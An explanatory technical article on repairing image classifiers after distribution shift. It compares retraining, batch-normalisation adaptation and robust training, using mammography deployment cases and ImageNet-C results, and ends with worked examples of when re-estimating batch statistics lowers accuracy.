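# Repairing a vision model after its images change: retraining, batch-normalisation adaptation and robust training compared

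## What goes wrong and the three ways to repair it

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "lorry" or "possible cancer", to a picture. It learns to do this from labelled pictures. Distribution shift is any difference between the data the model learned from (the source) and the data it is used on (the target). Such differences are common and often make a classifier less accurate. The three main remedies are to retrain the model on new labelled images, to re-estimate certain stored averages inside it from unlabelled images, or to train it beforehand to withstand change.

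*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example. The researchers ran Google's mammography classifier at 12 screening sites in London without affecting patients' care. The classifier scores each woman's mammograms and flags her to be recalled for further tests if the score is above a chosen threshold. The researchers had set that threshold on images from 2016, but the live images came from 2023. After about two weeks, the classifier was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

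The classifier ranked cases as well as it had on the older images, scoring a breast with cancer above one without about 98% of the time. But its threshold no longer fitted, and a stricter one cut the flagged share to 6.7% and 10%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem to a shift between 2016 and 2023. The scanner may be part of the cause, since in their older images a newer Hologic scanner already produced a recall rate of 10.9%, against 6.3% for its predecessor.

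Changes like this are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 British mammography systems of seven models, each model running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. It also describes an earlier study in which an upgrade to the image processing hardly changed how the images looked but made an AI recall several times as many women. Choosing a new threshold does not always solve the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to a commercial classifier in Switzerland, which then flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens device and 5.0% from a Philips device. On the Philips images, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found, and it still missed eight with a threshold chosen for that device alone.

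Most experiments on shift use a simpler measure, accuracy, which is the share of images the model labels correctly. Error is the share it labels incorrectly. The damage from a shift is the accuracy on source test images minus the accuracy on target images, in percentage points. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In the older British data, 98.3% of the women had no cancer, so a program that called everyone healthy would have been 98.3% accurate. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out a more basic problem: images in deployment arrive without correct labels, so accuracy is hard or impossible to measure.

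### What can change between source and target

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is the mix of images, P(y) the proportion of each class, P(y | x) the chance of each class given an image, and P(x | y) the range of appearances within a class. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change.

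Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, P(y | x), stays the same. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. For example, fog makes a traffic camera's pictures paler, but a lorry in them should still be labelled a lorry. Researchers can produce covariate shift by applying a corruption, meaning a synthetic change such as noise, blur, fog or compression, to ordinary photographs. A natural shift, between sets of unmodified images from different places, times or collectors, is rarely covariate shift alone, because several things tend to change together.

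*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a wildlife camera's training pictures are half foxes and half deer, and its owner moves it to a wood where 90% of the animals are deer. Foxes and deer look the same as before, so only P(y) has changed. If a blurry picture is twice as likely to come from a fox as from a deer, the chance that it shows a fox was 2/3 at the old site. At the new site it is (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 18%, so the best answer changes from fox to deer. A correction for label shift therefore reweights the classes without changing how the model processes the pixels.

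The relation between image and label can also change. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of change in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. In conditional shift, a class changes its appearance, as when a tumour looks different in another group of patients. In concept shift, the labelling rule changes, for instance when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria or when two clinics grade identical photographs of a retina differently. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to a changed labelling rule short of recalibrating the labels or annotating images again. If only the rule has changed, the images are the same as before, so unlabelled images cannot reveal the difference.

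A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that places waterbirds mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong would lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy, so training does little to stop it relying on the background. A target set with more waterbirds on land can also count as covariate shift, since the correct label for each picture has not changed. The separate name is useful because the fault lies in what the model learned, and correcting for brightness or blur will not fix it.

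Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a repair meant for one kind of shift can be useless or harmful against another. Lightly recalibrating a model's outputs often corrects for changed disease rates, but it may badly distort the model's probabilities if the real cause is a new scanner. The two causes are easy to confuse because changes in image quality and disease rates can affect the outputs in similar ways. In their mammography tests with 250 examinations, a detector that used only the model's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes. Detectors that compared image features detected at least 80%, unless the network supplying the features had random weights.

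### What a batch-normalisation layer computes

One of the three repairs depends on a particular component, the batch-normalisation (BN) layer, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. A convolutional network passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a channel: a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a bright patch, is present. During training the network processes images in batches. For each channel separately, the BN layer then does the following:

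1. It pools the channel's values over all images in the batch and all positions in the grid, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². With 32 images and a grid of 56 by 56, that is 100,352 values.
2. It normalises every value: x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε). (Here x is a single value in the channel, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable.) The results have mean 0 and variance very close to 1.
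3. It rescales them: y = γx̂ + β. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalisation wherever that helps.

After training, the first step uses fixed values of μ and σ² estimated from the training set, which most software keeps as running averages. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed these values so that the output would depend only on the input. If the layer kept using batch statistics, a photograph's label could depend on which other photographs were in the same batch. With μ and σ² fixed, the layer is a fixed multiplication and addition.

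A small calculation shows how this goes wrong. Suppose half of a channel's values are 2 and half are 6 in daylight training images. The stored mean is then 4 and the standard deviation is 2. Ignoring ε, and with γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns the values into −1 and +1. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so its outputs are 0 and 1.

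Now the light fades and the channel's values halve, to 1 and 3. With the stored statistics, the layer computes (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5 and (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5. Both are negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 for each and the contrast between them is lost. Later layers have weights suited to the old range, so the error carries through them too. But the dark images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and if the layer uses those statistics instead, it outputs −1 and +1 again.

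The recovery is perfect here only because the dimming rescaled the whole channel evenly. Schneider and colleagues explain that new statistics remove a covariate shift to the extent that it consists of changes in the means and variances inside the network. Rescaling cannot restore an edge that blur has removed. Recomputing the statistics also cannot distinguish a change in lighting from a change in subject, because a batch with an unusual mix of classes shifts the mean too.

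BN layers are standard in the convolutional networks that dominated computer vision in the late 2010s. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, list ResNet, DenseNet and ResNeXt as using them by default. Inception and MobileNet also have them. Most vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, use layer normalisation instead. It computes a fresh mean and variance from each input, so there are no stored statistics to replace.

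### The three repairs

Retraining means updating some or all of a model's weights on labelled target images, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which continues from the existing weights. Of the three repairs, only retraining can teach the model a new labelling rule. It requires labels, and the time they take depends on the task. Anyone can label a lorry in seconds, but a mammogram should ideally count as normal only after a follow-up screen, as Mackenzie and colleagues note. In Britain women attend screening every three years, so by the time a training set from a new scanner was fully confirmed, its images would be some years old.

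BN adaptation, also called AdaBN or prediction-time batch normalisation, replaces the stored means and variances with ones that each BN layer computes as a batch of unlabelled target images passes through the network. The weights, γ and β stay the same. In tests on artificially corrupted photographs, Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 images to beat the unadapted model and saw little further gain beyond 16 to 32. With fewer images, a blend of old and new statistics works better. The images have to share the same shift, which Benz and colleagues consider realistic for a self-driving car because the weather usually holds for a while. BN adaptation is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, the general term for changing a deployed model using unlabelled target images. Other forms exist for transformers.

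Robust training takes place before deployment. Developers add altered or deliberately perturbed images to the training set, gather data from several hospitals or cameras, or change the training objective, so that the model stays accurate when its images later change. They have to anticipate those changes, and a wrong guess can make the model less accurate. Benz and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on images with Gaussian noise (random speckle) made models better on noisy images but worse on images with fog or altered contrast.

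| | Retraining | BN adaptation | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for target images | Yes | No | No |
| Unlabelled target batches | Not required | Yes, often 8 to 32 images with the same shift | No |
| Foresight of the shift | No | No, but the model must have BN layers | Yes, at least of its general type |
| Computing time | A new training run, short or long | A pass through the network, with no training | Usually a longer original training run |
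| Delay before it takes effect | Time to collect, label and train | Time to collect a batch | None once the model is in use |
| Renewed validation | Before each new version goes live | In principle after each change of statistics | Before launch, and again if an unforeseen shift appears |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. New statistics can change the score of every image, so a threshold that suited the old scores may no longer suit the new ones. Checking the threshold requires labelled target images, which BN adaptation otherwise doesn't need. Hospitals already do such checks for ordinary classifiers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial at a Scottish screening service in which researchers tuned and validated the thresholds on past mammograms from the same setting. There is no time to do this when a system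 re-estimates its statistics every few minutes.

The repairs act at different times, so a developer can use more than one. Robust training comes first, BN adaptation can begin with the first batch of changed images, and retraining follows when labels exist. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish changes that improve a system while it is running from data that its operators save for later fine-tuning. Combining robust training with BN adaptation also increases accuracy further. On the corrupted photographs, Schneider and colleagues measured 39.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 58.1% for one with robust training. BN adaptation raised the robust model's accuracy to 64.5%.

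## Noise, blur and weather: corrupted ImageNet photographs

The corrupted photographs in that comparison come from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). ImageNet itself has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to corrupt only the validation images. Each image keeps its original label, so the change is close to a pure covariate shift.

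### The test set and its score

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption in four groups. Each type is applied at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. An ordinary ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used in most of these experiments, correctly labels 76.1% of the unaltered photographs and an average of 39.2% of the corrupted ones, with wide variation around that average.

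| Group | Where such corruptions arise | ResNet-50 accuracy, averaged over severities |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low light, faulty bits | Gaussian 29%, shot 27%, impulse 23% |
| Blur | Poor focus, frosted windows, movement | Defocus 39%, glass 26%, motion 39%, zoom 36% |
| Weather | Snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, daylight | Snow 32%, frost 38%, fog 46%, brightness 68% |
| Digital | Lighting, stretching, low resolution, compression | Contrast 39%, elastic 45%, pixelation 45%, JPEG 53% |

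Some corruptions are simply harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for a model's error on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are then:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

mCE = the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, times 100

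On Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong and ResNet-50 about 71%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 80. Its mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions is 76.7. Because mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors, not a percentage of images, it can exceed 100, as it does for SqueezeNet, a very small network that scores 104.4. The scaling also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. One extra point of error on brightness, where AlexNet's error is only 56.5%, raises the corruption error by 1.8, against 1.1 for impulse noise. For that reason the comparisons below mostly use plain accuracy.

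In the first tests, AlexNet lost about 35 points of accuracy when the photographs were corrupted, and ResNet-50, a newer network, lost about 37. Networks had become more accurate on clean photographs over the years, but noise and fog still reduced their accuracy by at least as much.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. In earlier experiments, networks trained on one kind of blur had failed on other kinds, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would be weak evidence of how well a network handles unfamiliar ones. Researchers can adjust a method's settings using four spare corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

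### Blending old and new statistics

The usual test on ImageNet-C presents one image at a time. Schneider and colleagues changed this. They split the 50,000 images that share a corruption and severity into batches of n, and re-estimated the BN statistics from each batch before the network labelled it. When n is small the estimates are unreliable, so they blended them with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_source + n/(N + n) × μ_target

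σ² = N/(N + n) × σ²_source + n/(N + n) × σ²_target

The stored statistics count as if they came from N additional images, where N is the pseudo-sample size. Setting N to 0 discards these statistics, and a very large N leaves the model as it was.

The dimmed channel from the previous section has a stored mean of 4 and a stored variance of 4, while the dark images have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. With N = 16 and n = 8, the stored statistics get a weight of 2/3 and the new ones 1/3. The blended mean is 3.33 and the blended variance is 3, for a standard deviation of 1.73. The channel's two values, 1 and 3, become −1.35 and −0.19. These are closer to the correct −1 and +1 than the −1.5 and −0.5 that the stored statistics gave, but both are still negative, so the ReLU turns them into 0. With 32 images, the weights swap to 1/3 and 2/3, the values become −1.18 and +0.24, and some of the contrast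 returns.

This channel would do better with N = 0, but others would not. Schneider and colleagues use a simple model that treats each image as one independent draw. In that model, the expected squared error of the blended mean has two parts:

[N/(N + n)]² × (μ_target − μ_source)² + n/(N + n)² × σ²_target

One part of the error comes from giving weight to the old mean, and the other from sampling noise. For the dimmed channel, the error is 1.79 with N = 16 and 0.125 with N = 0. If the corruption had not moved the mean, the error would be 0.014 with N = 16 and still 0.125 with N = 0. A ResNet-50 has roughly 26,500 such channels, and all of them use the same N. Schneider and colleagues chose N using the four spare corruptions, and recommend values between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

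| Unlabelled images per batch | N | mCE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stored statistics only) | – | 76.7 | 39.2% |
| 1 | 16 | 71.4 | about 44% |
| 8 | 32 | 65.0 | 48.6% |
| 32 | 64 | 62.2 | about 51% |
| All 50,000 | 0 | 62.2 | 50.7% |

(The two approximate accuracies are conversions from the mCE, using AlexNet's average error of 78.9%.)

Eight images give most of the benefit, and even one helps if the stored statistics keep most of the weight. With N = 1, a single image gets half the weight and the mCE rises to 117.8, worse than AlexNet. The stored statistics also help slightly with larger batches: 128 images with N = 128 give an mCE of 61.6, a little better than all 50,000 images with N = 0.

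Two other groups obtained similar results. Benz and colleagues replaced the statistics entirely, using 32 random images for each corruption and severity, and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an mCE of 60.28 with their own ResNet-50 and found little benefit from batches larger than 100. They also tried estimating the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and freezing them for later batches, which reduced performance only slightly. With frozen statistics, a photograph's predicted label no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

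Benz and colleagues tested which batch-normalisation (BN) statistics need replacing. On ImageNet-C, replacing only the means lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.2%, and replacing only the variances lowered it to 34.2%, so both have to change together. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to tiny pictures in ten classes, they replaced the statistics in one third of the network at a time and found that the layers nearest the image mattered most. Nado and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10-C, found that replacing the statistics in only the last BN layer made the model worse than no adaptation. A distortion in an early layer passes through every later one, and by the last layer its effects are too large for new statistics to undo.

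BN adaptation leaves the network's filters unchanged, so Schneider and colleagues conclude from the size of the accuracy gains that corrupted images still contain the patterns those filters detect.

### Four ways of changing the training images

Robust training for ImageNet-C aims to produce a network that withstands noise, blur and fog, but developers should not train it on the test versions of these corruptions. The four best-known methods of the period each expose the network to some other kind of variation instead.

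Stylised training aims to make a model rely less on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. The style-transfer program replaces the fine texture and mostly keeps the outlines, so texture is no longer a reliable clue to the label. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 chose the matching shape 81% of the time.

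Training on stylised images alone cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, but mixing them with the originals raised it to 74.6%. The network trained on stylised images was more accurate than the one trained on ordinary photographs under almost every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried. Blur was the exception, possibly because paintings are full of fine detail.

AugMix makes gentler changes. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it, or reducing its number of colour levels. They removed every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of brightness and contrast. For each training picture the procedure is:

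1. Make three altered copies, each with a random chain of one to three operations.
2. Average the copies pixel by pixel, using random weights.
3. Average the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.

If the original makes up 60% of the final picture and the copies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies contribute 20%, 12% and 8%. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and the averaging prevents this while keeping the results varied.

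AugMix also changes the training objective. The network processes the original and two AugMix versions of it, and produces class probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂. With M as their average, the loss is:

L(p₀, y) + λ × ⅓ [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)]

L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, λ sets the balance between L and the added term, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The added term is zero only when the three predictions agree. It therefore penalises a network that gives "lorry" a probability of 90% for the original and 40% for an altered copy, even if "lorry" is its top prediction both times.

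Adversarial noise training uses a second network to find the most damaging noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, built a small generator that turns random numbers into noise, independently for each pixel and with a fixed total strength. They train the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it:

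min over the classifier, max over the generator, of the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the classifier and δ is the generated noise. Half of every batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays resistant to them. At intervals, Rusak and colleagues replace the generator with one trained from scratch, which they found crucial. A variant that generates noise in small clumps improved accuracy on images corrupted with snow, which the clumps resemble.

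Ordinary Gaussian noise was nearly as useful. Rusak and colleagues found that it beat almost all earlier methods for ResNet-50 if they tuned its strength carefully. The work described in the previous section, in which noise training harmed accuracy on fog and contrast, used a different recipe. Those researchers trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image, while Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network and kept half of each batch clean. Because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, which might have inflated the result, they checked the other groups of corruptions separately and found equivalent gains. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise prepares a network so well for other kinds of noise because they all shift the BN statistics in similar ways.

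*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through a network that would normally return a similar photograph. One such network compresses and reconstructs images, and another sharpens them. DeepAugment randomly damages the network as the photograph passes through, for instance by setting some weights to zero, reversing their signs or swapping them around. The output still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears and textures. Training then uses the two distorted sets alongside the clean one. On a 200-class subset of ordinary ImageNet photographs, DeepAugment and AugMix together left the error almost unchanged, at 8.0% against 7.9% without them.

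Researchers have not fully settled why these methods help with corruptions that were absent from training. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) relates the benefit to how many of the altered images stay close to the original. AugMix produces many such images and did very well in the paper's tests, while a style augmentation that produced none gave no gain. The stylised network in the next table does gain six points, but that is the smallest gain of the four. The texture explanation has also weakened, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations in which several assumptions about texture and shape bias failed to hold.

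### The repairs side by side

Schneider and colleagues applied BN adaptation to networks trained in all of these ways. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C. The last column uses all 50,000 images for the ordinary network and 4,096 for the others.

| Training | Stored statistics | Adapted, 8 images | Adapted, thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| Stylised | 45.2% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
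| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 50.4% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| Adversarial noise + stylised | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, larger network (ResNeXt-101) | 65.2% | 68.2% | 70.3% |

Batch-normalisation adaptation alone adds 11.5 points to an ordinary ResNet-50, and the best robust training alone adds 18.9. Together they add 25.3 points, less than the 30.4 they would add if their gains were fully additive.

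Most of the missing 5.1 points is due to the robust network making fewer errors to begin with, 41.9% instead of 60.8%. BN adaptation removes about 19% of the ordinary network's errors, and the same share of the robust network's errors would be 7.9 points. The actual gain was 6.4, so only about 1.5 of the missing points may come from the two repairs fixing the same errors. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern when adapting with 32 images, which raised the accuracy of the combined DeepAugment and AugMix network from 58.1% to 63.3%.

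The best choice of robust training can depend on whether the model will be adapted afterwards. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix by 2.1 points when the model uses its stored batch-normalisation statistics, but AugMix leads by 1.8 points after adaptation with thousands of images. Adding stylised images to adversarial noise training improves results by 2.2 points before full adaptation but gives no improvement afterwards.

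Used alone, robust training gives a larger gain than BN adaptation, but BN adaptation can be applied to a network someone else has trained. Schneider and colleagues tested adaptation on 25 pretrained networks from ten families, and it lowered the mCE of every one, typically by about 10 points.

### Where new statistics gain little or nothing

The gains come from a favourable test in which every image in a batch has the same corruption at the same severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023), in *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, found that statistics from one corruption often make a network much worse on others, unless the two are similar, such as two kinds of noise. They store a set of statistics for each corruption and use a small detector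 to choose among them for every image, which raises accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 4 points. The detector needs examples of each corruption in advance.

Even when the corruption is constant, adaptation can lower accuracy if the corruption did little damage. Benz and colleagues tested a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C at middle severity. Adaptation raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3% but lowered its accuracy on brightened pictures from 90.4% to 82.6%. They also trained copies of the network directly on each corruption as a rough upper limit, and these reached 87.6% on Gaussian noise and 91.6% on brightness. Adaptation therefore closed a little over half of the gap on noise. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, Schneider and colleagues found that full adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error on all 15 corruptions.

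The most important exception for later models concerns the amount of training data. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, some of them pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

| ResNeXt-101 version | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| Same size, Instagram pre-training | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger, Instagram pre-training | 45.7 | 47.3 |

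Adaptation improved the ImageNet network by almost ten points, but it did not help the pre-trained version of the same network and made the larger pre-trained one worse. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation worsened the results of Noisy Student, a network pre-trained on 300 million pictures. Their explanation is that such a large collection probably contains many noisy, blurred and badly lit photographs, so the stored statistics already reflect them and a small batch gives a poorer estimate. This is plausible, but neither group looked through the pre-training pictures to confirm it.

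Comparing batch normalisation with group normalisation helps test whether batch normalisation causes the trouble. Group normalisation computes means and variances over groups of channels within a single image, so it has no stored statistics that can go out of date. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, better than the 76.7 with batch normalisation and stored statistics but much worse than the 62.2 with batch normalisation after adaptation. The order was the same for the deeper ResNet-152, at 65.4, 69.3 and 58.0 respectively. Benz and colleagues trained their own networks and measured 43.6% accuracy with group normalisation and 40.2% with batch normalisation.

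Corruptions disturb both batch-normalised and group-normalised networks. In a batch-normalised network, part of the disturbance shows up in a few numbers that can be replaced, while in a group-normalised network it is spread through the weights. This gives batch normalisation an advantage only when each batch contains a single type of corruption. On the shuffled corruptions, the group-normalised ResNet-50 had an error of 57.3%, against 60.9% for the adapted batch-normalised one.

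### Predicting the damage without labels

The same statistics can give an early warning. Schneider and colleagues measured how far a corruption moves them, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much one distribution has to move and stretch to become another. For two bell curves its square is:

W² = (μ_source − μ_target)² + (σ_source − σ_target)²

For the dimmed channel, the squared distance is (4 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. Blending with 8 dark images reduces it to 2.3, and blending with 32 reduces it to 0.6. Schneider and colleagues divide each channel's result by its source variance, so that channels with large values do not dominate, and average the distance over the network's layers.

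Within a group of corruptions, error rises almost linearly with this distance. To forecast error, a developer corrupts some labelled source images, for example with speckle noise at five strengths, measures the distance and error at each strength, and fits a line. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the line for noise was error = 1.7 + 24.7 × distance. If unlabelled images with another kind of noise have a distance of 2, the predicted error is about 51%.

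For a ResNet-50 with stored statistics, these forecasts missed the true error by an average of 5.8 points for noise, 7.0 for the digital corruptions, and about 11 for both blur and weather. On average they were too low in all four groups; in the weather group, the mean forecast was 42.9% and the true mean error was 53.9%. The forecasts are accurate enough to raise an alarm, but not to certify that a model is still safe to use. They also require knowing which group the corruption belongs to, and Schneider and colleagues computed the distances from full sets of 50,000 images, many more than adaptation needs.

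Even after adaptation has updated the statistics in every BN layer, a larger distance still predicts higher error, so means and variances capture only part of a corruption's effect.

### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

The accuracies above are for convolutional networks from 2020, mostly trained on ImageNet alone. Current vision models are trained on far larger datasets, and many are transformers without BN layers. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a Meta image model that learns general features without labels. Its developers trained a simple classifier on top of the model using ordinary ImageNet photographs. They got the best ImageNet-C result among the models they compared, without BN adaptation or special corruption training for the classifier.

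Such results raise the question of whether ImageNet-C still tests anything unfamiliar, and *LAION-C* (2025) argues that it does not. LAION, a huge set of pictures and captions from the web, already contains noisy and blurred images, so these corruptions are not new to a model trained on it. *LAION-C* therefore replaces them with six artificial distortions, designed to be unlike anything common on the web, and tests models on 16 broad classes. These distortions are less realistic, since few cameras will produce a distortion that is absent from the web. There is some evidence that the older synthetic corruptions are realistic, since Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these.

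A model trained on some noisy pictures can still lose accuracy on noisy images. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its accuracy fell visibly from severity 3 upwards for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 upwards for shot noise. Those were the only two corruptions that caused consistent drops across different versions of the image network. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable, which suggests that some of the remaining error on ImageNet-C cannot be repaired.

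In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of milder change, such as JPEG compression and adjustments of brightness or contrast. The models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents an image, were generally not stable under these changes, and classifiers that relied on them lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues propose fine-tuning the models to make the embeddings steadier, and report that this does not reduce their usefulness. This suggests that some form of robust training is still useful after web-scale pre-training.

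Newer benchmarks also cover vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes MMRobust-Bench, which applies 14 corruptions to seven existing tests. On this benchmark, accuracy on clean pictures correlates only weakly with robustness, so the most accurate model may not be the safest choice for a poor camera. The same review describes a comparison of 84 CLIP models, which found that the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also describes a finding similar to the dimmed channel, in which CLIP's embeddings bunch together as corruptions become more severe, and differences shrink both between and within classes.

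## When re-estimating batch statistics lowers accuracy

Re-estimating BN statistics improved an ordinary ResNet-50 on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. However, Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, found that BN adaptation helps significantly with only a narrow set of shifts and makes the model worse on several others.

### The shift that new statistics undo exactly

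The best case for BN adaptation is a shift that turns every value x in a channel into

x′ = ax + b

with the same scale a and offset b for every image and every position in the grid. Suppose the source values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a is positive. The shifted values then have mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Ignoring ε, a BN layer with the new statistics computes:

(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

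The right-hand side is what the layer computed before the shift, so the shift has no further effect. The dimmed channel in the first section is an example, with a = ½ and b = 0.

Burns and Steinhardt suggest why some real shifts come close to this. Suppose a filter responds to green, which the network associates with frogs, and every picture becomes greener. A slightly green picture is then no longer evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean corrects for that. If blur weakens every edge, an edge filter's outputs move towards zero, and dividing by their smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

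The derivation fails if a and b differ between images or between parts of an image. It also fails if the batch contains a different mix of subjects from the training set. Burns and Steinhardt built a small numerical example of each failure and reproduced each one with real photographs.

### A batch with different class proportions

Suppose a model separates two equally common classes using a single number, x. In both classes x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is −2 in the first class and 2 in the second. The model chooses the first class when x is below 0 and the second otherwise, and gets 2.3% of cases wrong.

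Now the lower class rises from 1/2 to 7/8 of cases, while both curves stay where they are. If nobody touches the model, its error is still 2.3%, because it makes mistakes equally often in both classes. But the mean of x has moved from 0 to:

7/8 × (−2) + 1/8 × 2 = −1.5

BN adaptation adds 1.5 to every value to bring the mean back to 0. This centres the lower class on −0.5, so 30.9% of its cases land above 0 and the model misclassifies them. The upper class is centred on 3.5, and the model almost never misclassifies it. The overall error is 7/8 of 30.9%, or 27%. Aligning the variances as well makes no difference here, because scaling the values around 0 does not change their signs.

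Burns and Steinhardt used CIFAR-10-C for the test on real images. With all ten classes present, adaptation raised their network's accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. They then adapted it on images from fewer and fewer classes, while still letting it choose any of the ten labels. Its accuracy fell steadily, to below 50% with a single class.

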